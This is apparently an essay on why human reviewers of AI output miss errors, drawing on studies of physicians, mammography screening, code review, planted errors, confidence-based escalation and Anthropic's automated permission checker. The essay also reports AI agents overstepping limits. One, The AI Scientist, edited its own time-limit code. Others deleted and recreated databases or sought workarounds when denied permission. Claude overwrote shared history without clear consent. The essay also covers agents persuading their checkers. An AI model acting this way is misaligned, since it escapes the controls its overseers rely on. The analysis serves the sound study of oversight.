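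One group of physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This didn't improve performance, although people often recommend it as a cure for automation bias. In the last step, that group got 52% right, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With so few participants, the 13-point gap could easily be smaller or absent in a larger trial, so it isn't enough to conclude that judging first does harm. One possible reason judging first didn't help is that physicians may find it difficult to classify heart sounds on their own, which would make their independent views less reliable.

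Neely lists other limits: the study tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. The AI's reliability also only ever went down, so the physicians were both most tired and most practiced when it was at its worst. Neely still doubts that a claims assessor approving an agent's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. That might be too pessimistic, because a claims assessor can look up the policy, while physicians judging a heart sound have no written answer to check.

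The physicians' job wasn't quite monitoring, because each had to make a diagnosis and the AI's errors were common from the second step on. If people have trouble noticing that half of a machine's answers are wrong, they could take a long time to notice the insurer's error rate rising from 2% to 4%.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together on a task of this kind comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomized trial of 105,934 Swedish women. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram's risk. Low-risk images went to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them.

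*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Radiologists detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both. Earlier results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

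The saving is roughly what the design should produce. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader. If the other 10% went to two readers, the average was 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, or 45% fewer.

The university and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) both report 12% fewer interval cancers. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without, and the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues established that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, the margin they had set in advance, though it met that margin rather narrowly. The result is still impressive for this purpose, because the radiologists did little more than half the reading.

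The improvement in sensitivity may also overstate the reduction in interval cancers. By ecancer's figures, screening found 76 more cancers with AI than without it (338 versus 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Some were probably caught more than two years early, which is the purpose of screening. Others may have been growths that would never have caused trouble. Either kind raises the calculated sensitivity without reducing the number of cancers that women discovered between screenings.

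This evidence bears on the worry about monitors, although the radiologists did more than monitor, because they read the mammogram itself and decided whether to call the woman back. About nine in ten images arrived with a low risk rating, and a single radiologist then had to catch whatever the software had underrated, which is fairly close to checking a machine that is usually right. If radiologists had passed these images with little scrutiny, and the AI had missed many cancers among them, interval cancers should have gone up.

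Several features of the arrangement could explain why they didn't:

- A radiologist looked at every image, so the evidence that could contradict the AI was already on the screen. The insurer's reviewer has to go and find it.
- The AI concentrated human effort where cancer was more likely. This probably also made cancer less rare in the images that two people read, which should have made it easier to find.
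- The total amount of reading fell, whereas the insurer's reviewer had more and more letters to read.
- The radiologists had moderate to high experience, and reading mammograms was already their profession.

The AI may also have been very good. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98). If the software in MASAI was similarly capable, the single reader had few of its mistakes to catch, and the low number of interval cancers is weak evidence of how well that reader would have caught them. MASAI compared two complete ways of working, so it can't separate the radiologists' contribution from the software's or show which of the four features mattered most.

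Results elsewhere were similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's national program adopted AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, while reading work fell by a third and false positives also fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither program assigned women at random, so differences between the patients or the radiologists may explain some of the increase. MASAI used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country.

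MASAI could also count the cancers that radiologists had missed, because it followed the women for two years and a missed cancer usually becomes apparent. An insurer gets no such signal about the claims it has wrongly paid.

### Code review

The growth of AI output should be easiest to see in programming. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, agents work overnight and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning. Removing approval prompts therefore postpones the human check and gives the reviewer a larger piece of work to judge.

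If the reviewers' hours stay the same, 25% more pull requests leave 20% less time for each. That is a small change compared with the tenfold steps in the insurer example. Auto mode may not have caused the increase, since teams that adopt new tools early may have been speeding up anyway. Anthropic doesn't report how long people at these companies spent on reviews, how many changes were waiting, or how many defects turned up after release. The number of pull requests shipped would also go up if reviewers had become less careful.

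Besides the code-review shortcuts described earlier, Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who work with coding agents mostly rely on quick, automatic judgment. Even experienced developers lean too heavily on an agent when they work slightly outside their expertise, for example in a programming language new to them. These findings explain how a bug could get past a reviewer, but they don't show whether more bugs get through as AI writes more of the code.

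To find out, one would need the review time per change, the number of changes waiting and the number of defects that escape review, all from the same teams. Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. Review time per change may fall because the changes are smaller. An empty queue could mean that reviewers are prompt or that they are careless. Escaped defects rise with the amount of code even if review is as good as before. A team that goes from 100 changes a month and 5 escaped defects to 200 changes and 10 defects has twice as many problems to fix, but the rate is still 5 per 100 changes. If its agents write worse code than its programmers did, its reviewers must have improved.

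### Volume, or just weak monitoring?

Much of this evidence shows that people monitor poorly at a given workload. Only a few of the findings involve a change in the amount of work, so the rest don't show whether people monitor worse as output grows.

| Finding | What changed | What it shows about volume |
|---|---|---|
| Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts | Prompts already answered | Detection falls as prompts add up, unless the late testers were different people |
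| Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when each visit had more | Reminders per visit | Attention to each one falls, though many dismissals may be correct |
| People took part in 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones | Complexity, and with it the number of steps | People take part less often; nothing about detection |
| Swedish radiologists did 44% less reading without a clear rise in missed cancers | Amount of reading, along with the AI's help | Less work went with good results, but the AI may deserve the credit |
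| Users of auto mode shipped 25% more pull requests | Output | Nothing about detection |
| Testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands overall | Nothing | Nothing; monitoring was weak |
| Users approved 93% and later 97% of prompts | The date, and probably the model | Nothing, not even about detection |
| Experienced users approved automatically and interrupted more often | The user's experience | Nothing |
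| Few physicians noticed that an AI had got worse | The AI's reliability | Nothing; noticing was weak even when errors were common |

The fall within the testers' sessions is the closest match to the claim about growth, but it comes from a comparison that may not have been random. Unlike the insurer's reviewers, the testers didn't have less time for each item as far as Anthropic reports, only more prompts already completed. None of these studies tested the same people with ten times as many items in the same number of hours. They support the insurer example's premise that detection falls as the load grows, but not the specific fall from 80% to 50% to 10%.

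They also cast doubt on the original example's starting point. If a reviewer with plenty of time catches only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did, about 3.5 of the 4 wrong letters get through in a day of 200. At 20,000 letters, a reviewer who catches nothing misses 400. Missed errors then grow about 116-fold as output grows 100-fold, compared with 450-fold in the original example. Nearly all of that growth comes from the larger number of errors, because the reviewer caught so few to begin with.

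## Ways to support, change or replace the role

An organization whose monitors miss most errors can help them watch better, change what they are given to check, or hand routine checking to software and fixed limits. Researchers have tested many of these measures, but rarely by counting the errors that employees catch in their normal work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most writing on oversight is either conceptual or relies on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The results below give the insurer reason to try a measure on its own letters, but it can't use them to predict how much its reviewer would improve.

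### Breaks, rotation and practice

Breaks are the simplest way to support a monitor. Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour's rest, but researchers now mostly test much shorter breaks. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* describes experiments with breaks of 3 to 10 minutes. How people spend the break seems to matter less than having one. *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* compared rest with exercise in the middle of an attention task and found that they restored vigilance about equally. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* cites a meta-analysis of five vigilance experiments in which looking at pictures of nature did not have a significantly larger effect than the control conditions. The insurer can probably let its reviewers spend their breaks however they like.

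Breaks only help with fatigue. A reviewer who comes back from a break still expects the next letter to be fine, because 98% of them are. Breaks can also make the review worse if the quota stays the same, because they leave less time for each letter. Four ten-minute breaks leave 440 minutes for 240 letters, or 110 seconds each instead of 120.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. An insurer could have each reviewer decide some claims by hand every week, which would also preserve the skill that checking requires. They also suggest dividing long-running or high-stakes work into shifts. Letters suit rotation because each can be checked on its own. An agent halfway through a long task is harder to hand over, since the next person has to learn what it has already done and why. Bainbridge's plant operators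 had the same problem, and came in early to get a feel for the process.

### Planted errors

Another way to keep people alert is to plant known errors in the output and see whether they catch them. Airports already do this with software called threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who report the threat learn immediately afterward that it was fictitious. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the fake threats make targets less rare and give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. The results also give a detection rate for each screener. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

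In an experiment, planted targets helped people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the 250 real pictures contained one. In some sessions, one group also saw 50 extra pictures scattered among the real ones. These all contained a T, and the students were told afterwards where it was. The other group saw a block of 50 extra pictures in the middle of the session, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed around 2% or lower.

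This result stands out because many other remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including showing people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at yet and making them wait before they could answer. The failure of enforced waiting suggests that a gate with a minimum reading time may not work well either. The insurer can keep a letter on the screen for 144 seconds, but the reviewer may spend most of that time thinking about something else.

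Planting errors may mainly help reviewers find the kinds of errors that are planted. When students searched for both a T and an O, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's eyes toward similar shapes without making them inspect more of each picture. An insurer that plants wrong names might therefore make a reviewer better at spotting wrong names but not misread clauses. The insurer also can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

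Planted errors must look real, too. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to judge 600 of the airport's projected images. In 34% of the images, the screeners found visual flaws or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. The average score at this airport was 88%, but if screeners learn to look for signs of fakery, a high score no longer means that they would find a real weapon. The insurer could avoid some of this by reusing real errors from past audits, with the names and dates changed.

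In a day of 240 letters with 5 errors, planting 21 more wrong letters would raise the error rate that the reviewer sees from 2% to 10%. After 20 working days, the reviewer would have seen 420 planted letters, enough to give the insurer its first estimate of the reviewer's detection rate on such errors, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The reviewer would have about 9% more to read, and the insurer would need a reliable way to stop any planted letter that the reviewer passes from reaching a claimant.

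Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest tracking whether review time falls while approvals stay constant, or whether a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that all this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use for performance reviews. People also adapt to whatever their employer measures. A reviewer who knows that the software times each letter can leave it open for longer.

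### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

To prevent anchoring, an organization can have people record their own view before the software shows them the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues include this in their inventory, partly because it leaves a record to examine later. However, it did not improve performance in the heart-sound trial.

Judging first means doing the AI's work again, and this extra work is easier to establish than the benefit. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants overseeing an AI that graded student tests mostly began by grading the tests themselves and comparing the results. An insurer whose reviewers did the same would lose much of the time that the AI was meant to save. Some participants then concentrated on tests with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and cases where points missing from the AI's grade would make a student fail. The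 insurer could likewise reserve independent judgment for refusals of large claims and a small random sample.

Milder versions are less burdensome for users. The software can ask an approver "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments, or let people decide whether to see the AI's suggestion. The question probably works best when it is rare, since someone who has to answer it 240 times a day will start pasting in the same sentence. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, which gives vendors a reason not to build them.

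### Interfaces built for oversight

A better review screen could help if reviewers miss errors because they don't know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that produced no error message. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. More time or a longer log wouldn't necessarily help such reviewers.

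Passi and Singh describe a more useful kind of display from the fruit fly laboratory. An agent had to label when each of a fly's legs was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. Since a walking fly alternates its legs, one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This takes seconds to check, without reading the agent's log. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is off by one video frame, a small error that can occur when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one. A display that makes one kind of error obvious may make people too confident that there are no others.

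Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. The assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and the tutors read anonymized conversations and commented on how it should have behaved. They found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments made any difference. After two months, the researchers added six features, and the tutors used them for about three weeks:

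- a filter for choosing which conversations to review;
- a page for sharing interesting conversations with other tutors;
- an inbox with feedback on their comments;
- a way to save conversations for later;
- a way to message students;
- a one-time change to the assistant's behavior, based on the tutors' comments.

The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page most. They still didn't know whether their comments mattered, because nothing they wrote affected the assistant apart from that one change. They also contradicted themselves and each other about what good behavior was. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, since somebody has to decide what the assistant should do. The insurer would have the same problem if it had never told its reviewers how generous to be with borderline claims.

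The study measured how the tutors experienced their work but didn't count the errors they caught, so it doesn't show whether the filter helped them catch more. Tutors used the filter to find conversations that interested them, which may not be the ones with the most mistakes. A reviewer who picks the interesting letters will probably stay alert longer, but nobody could estimate the AI's error rate from that selection.

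### Escalation by confidence

An organization can send the person only the cases where they are likely to be useful, instead of helping them watch everything. The simplest filter escalates a claim when the AI's estimated chance of being wrong exceeds a fixed threshold. Machine-learning researchers have developed a more careful approach, called learning to defer, which also takes into account how likely the person is to be wrong.

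Suppose that for a given claim the AI has a chance p of deciding wrongly and a human handler has a chance h. A wrong decision costs L, and the handler's time costs c. If the AI decides, the expected cost is pL. If the handler decides, it is hL + c. The system should therefore hand over the claim when

p > h + c/L

If a handler is wrong 2% of the time and costs €10 per claim, the threshold is about 5.3% (2% + 3.3%) for a €300 windshield error and about 2.1% for an €8,000 fire error. The "learning" means estimating p and h for each type of claim from past cases with known answers. Suppose the photographs are so blurry that the AI is wrong 10% of the time and handlers 15%. A filter based only on the AI's uncertainty would escalate these claims and make the results worse, whereas this rule leaves them with the AI.

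An AI's ability to identify its doubtful answers can matter more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second system probably needed less review because it was better at telling which of its answers were doubtful. At 2,000 claims a day, the insurer's handlers would have 192 fewer cases to review with the second system, but a manager who compared only accuracy would think the two products were almost the same.

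The rule can go wrong when its estimates become outdated. If handlers get so many claims that they rush and are wrong 8% of the time, the windshield threshold should rise to about 11.3%. A system still set to a 2% error rate for handlers will keep sending them claims that the AI would decide better. The rule also won't escalate claims on which the AI is confident and wrong. To look for those, the insurer can mix a few random unflagged claims into the handlers' queue without marking them.

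### Plans and batches

Organizations can also change how much work a person reviews at once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Stopping this often can produce many prompts. With batch review, the agent instead finishes a logical piece of work and presents all the changes together, so the person can see how they fit.

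This can help reviewers catch errors that are recognizable only in context. A command to delete a folder may look harmless until the reviewer sees that a later step needs the folder. But a batch can also hide an error. *Smaller Batches Sharper Eyes*, a personal blog post by ppb1701, describes a thirty-file change that is mostly new spacing and moved brackets but includes two lines that alter what the program does. By the twentieth file, the reviewer is skimming. The blogger recommends giving each change a single purpose and keeping reformatting separate. This advice is based on experience, not data, but it fits the research on rare targets, since removing harmless changes makes the important ones less rare.

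Batch review is suitable only for actions that someone can undo. A programmer can reject a set of code changes in the morning, but can't take back an email that the agent sent overnight. Reviewing a plan beforehand avoids that problem, and the high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people engage with them. But agents revise their plans as they work. A reviewer who approves a plan to "check earlier claims" may not know that the agent will later contact a garage, so the software would have to ask for approval again whenever the agent departs from the plan in a way that matters.

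### Audits that stop the machine

An audit protects more people if a bad result stops the system. Suppose the insurer's auditor checks 200 letters a day and recognizes 80% of the wrong ones, and the insurer halts the AI on any day when the auditor finds eight or more. The chance of a halt then depends on the true error rate:

| True error rate | Errors the auditor finds on average | Chance of a halt that day |
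|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | 3.2 | 1.6% |
| 4% | 6.4 | 31% |
| 10% | 16 | Over 99% |

The rule is very good at detecting a collapse, but if the error rate only doubles, it takes about three days on average to halt the AI, and the insurer keeps sending letters in the meantime. In normal times, the rule halts the AI needlessly about once every 60 working days. Setting the limit at six would catch a doubled error rate sooner but would cause a false halt about every ten days.

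These figures assume that the auditor's detection rate stays at 80%. An auditor who gets careless finds fewer errors, so the system appears more accurate and a halt becomes less likely. The insurer should therefore plant errors in the audit sample as well. False halts leave thousands of claimants waiting, and a manager who has been through two of them will want to raise the limit. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its access or demand that it redo the work.

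### Automated checks

Software can replace the watcher for routine items, such as matching the payee's name to the policy, which takes no judgment. Claude Code's auto mode goes further and uses an AI model to decide whether the user has authorized each risky action. The agent can read files and edit its current project without this check, since reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits later.

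The check has two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested the stages in March 2026 on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
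| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many of the actions the check is meant to stop. Anthropic chose this balance because constant interruptions would defeat the purpose of the mode. If, for illustration, 10 in 10,000 actions were harmful, both stages together would block about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. The agent handles most blocks itself by looking for a safer way to do the task. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

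The 17% is a rough estimate based on 9 of 52 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It may also be too low, because Anthropic collected cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the test left out actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes, and Claude might overwrite the project's shared history. The check would detect the risk but treat the vague request as consent. A human reviewer might make the same mistake, but the programmer who made the request knows what they meant. Automated checks are therefore a better substitute for an outside reviewer than for the person who gave the agent its task.

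### Limits set in advance

A limit works even if nobody notices an error. If the insurer's AI has no access to medical records, it can't email them to a garage, however tired the reviewer is. Mitchell and colleagues also see limits as a way to save human attention for the decisions that need it.

There is little direct evidence about how well people set these limits. Faas and colleagues say that researchers have yet to study this form of oversight empirically. A limit can fail if the agent is able to rewrite it. Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

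According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing...*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, described a related problem to the technology news site The Register. An agent told to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it. If the agent is told only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to get the same result. Brandwine said that Amazon got much better results by also explaining why the deletion would do harm. Amazon combines fixed prohibitions with a maximum level of access for each agent and narrower permissions for each task.

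Strict limits also create work, because every legitimate task that needs wider access requires an exception, and employees want powerful agents. Anthropic found that many users had written broad rules that let whole classes of commands run without approval. Auto mode switches off the broadest of these rules when it starts, because otherwise some of the most dangerous commands would bypass the check. An insurer that lets its staff grant exceptions should review them regularly, or the limits may apply to almost nothing after a year.

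### Who checks the checker?

Adding a checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the person or machine it backs up. Suppose the insurer's AI writes 100 wrong letters, a software check misses 17 of them, and a human reviewer who reads all 100 misses 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer misses about a fifth of the 17, so only 3 or 4 get past both. If the same letters are hard for both, the reviewer might miss 15 of the 17. Each checker's detection rate is the same in both cases, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the difference. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers found this kind of overlap, with people catching a smaller share of the dangerous commands that auto mode had missed.

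An AI and its checker can make the same mistake if they rely on the same information. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes an incident at Amazon that the company blamed on an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". A second AI or a conscientious colleague using the same wiki might well have confirmed the advice. Similarly, if an insurer's AI and software check both read last year's policy wording, the check will approve an answer based on a clause that has since been removed.

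Checkers can also share mistakes if one persuades the other. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's check so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It found that including those explanations, along with the results of the agent's actions, made the check worse at catching overeager behavior. Hiding the explanations protects against persuasion, but two models with similar training may still miss the same errors. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a slower form of persuasion with human checkers. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce summaries that are easy to skim.

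Evidence from outside the chain helps with this problem. Another layer of checking doesn't solve it, because that layer would need checking too. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure for testing AI judges of scientific work. The tester establishes the correct answer independently, then introduces a single known error and sees whether the judge finds it, both when asked neutrally and when told to look for errors. The judge has to locate the error and recalculate the result. The insurer could do the same with a few hundred claims that experienced adjusters have decided from the full files. Giving the same test letters to the software and the reviewer would also show how often both miss the same errors. The test depends on the adjusters' answers being correct, and it needs new cases whenever the policies change.

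### What should institutions do?

Mitchell and colleagues propose redesigning the work around the overseer. They want developers to design agents for the limits of human attention and employers to provide breaks, training and suitable incentives. They would also separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the output is approved. No single measure is enough, in their view, but several, such as breaks and planted errors, still work when the overseer's judgment has faded.

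They consider the objection that people will simply adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply, fairly, that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize while it keeps working. Cost is a harder objection. An insurer has to pay reviewers for the time they spend taking breaks, practicing without the AI and reading planted letters, and nobody has shown that these measures together catch enough extra errors to justify the expense. If they don't, an insurer might do better to spend the money on a more accurate AI or on more adjusters.

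Passi and Singh think it is a mistake to make the user the main safety mechanism. They would divide responsibility between the builders of agents, who can make an agent's work easy to inspect and constrain, and the organizations that deploy agents, which control time, staffing and authority. Builders should let a user click on part of an output and see the steps behind it. Deployers should insist on access to logs and independent investigation as a condition of buying the product.

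When two companies share a duty, there is a risk that neither will take responsibility for it. After a wrongful refusal, the vendor can blame the insurer's staffing, and the insurer can blame the vendor's screen. Contracts that specify each company's duties can reduce this risk, but a small insurer may have no power to negotiate with a large AI company. Passi and Singh concede that the market often rewards agents that work without interruption over agents whose work is easy to inspect, so their plan probably needs pressure from regulators or large customers.

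Brandwine doubts that people can keep up this kind of watching. He expects someone who repeatedly approves an agent's actions to do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. He compares them to a new hospital nurse who responds to every alarm at first but gradually stops after many false ones. Amazon's alternative is what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, the logs record which person it acted for, and that person is responsible for the results even if they didn't approve each step.

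In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) points out that Amazon sells services for running agents and would benefit if customers stopped putting a person at every step. Hembree doesn't think this makes Brandwine wrong, and the evidence on monitoring mostly supports Brandwine. But ppb1701, whose wife worked as a nurse, objects that the hospital story leaves out understaffing. If nurses miss alarms partly because they have too many patients, hiring more nurses would help.

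The more serious objection is that accountability doesn't detect errors. Knowing whose agent deleted the database helps after the fact, and the prospect of blame may make people more careful when they set the agent up. But someone who is responsible for an agent they can't follow is close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Amazon itself seems to think that human review still has a place. According to Wharton, it added senior engineer reviews of AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents. This is compatible with Brandwine's view if the engineers review a limited number of important changes, but much less so if changes start to queue up for their review.

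Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes faulty systems look acceptable. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The plan would then need public review and approval. Michigan's unemployment agency would have had trouble meeting these requirements for MIDAS.

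Green's proposal could also block systems that would improve on existing decisions. Human officials make mistakes too, and an agency that has to prove its case in advance may keep a slow and unfair process because nobody demands evidence for the existing one. The evidence can also go out of date within months if the vendor replaces the model. Still, the demand is reasonable for a private company like the insurer. Before launch, it could run the AI on old claims for a month, plant errors among the letters and measure how many its reviewers catch at the pace it intends to set. If they catch 20%, the insurer knows before any claimant gets a letter that it needs a different arrangement. It would have to pay to repeat the test after each major update.
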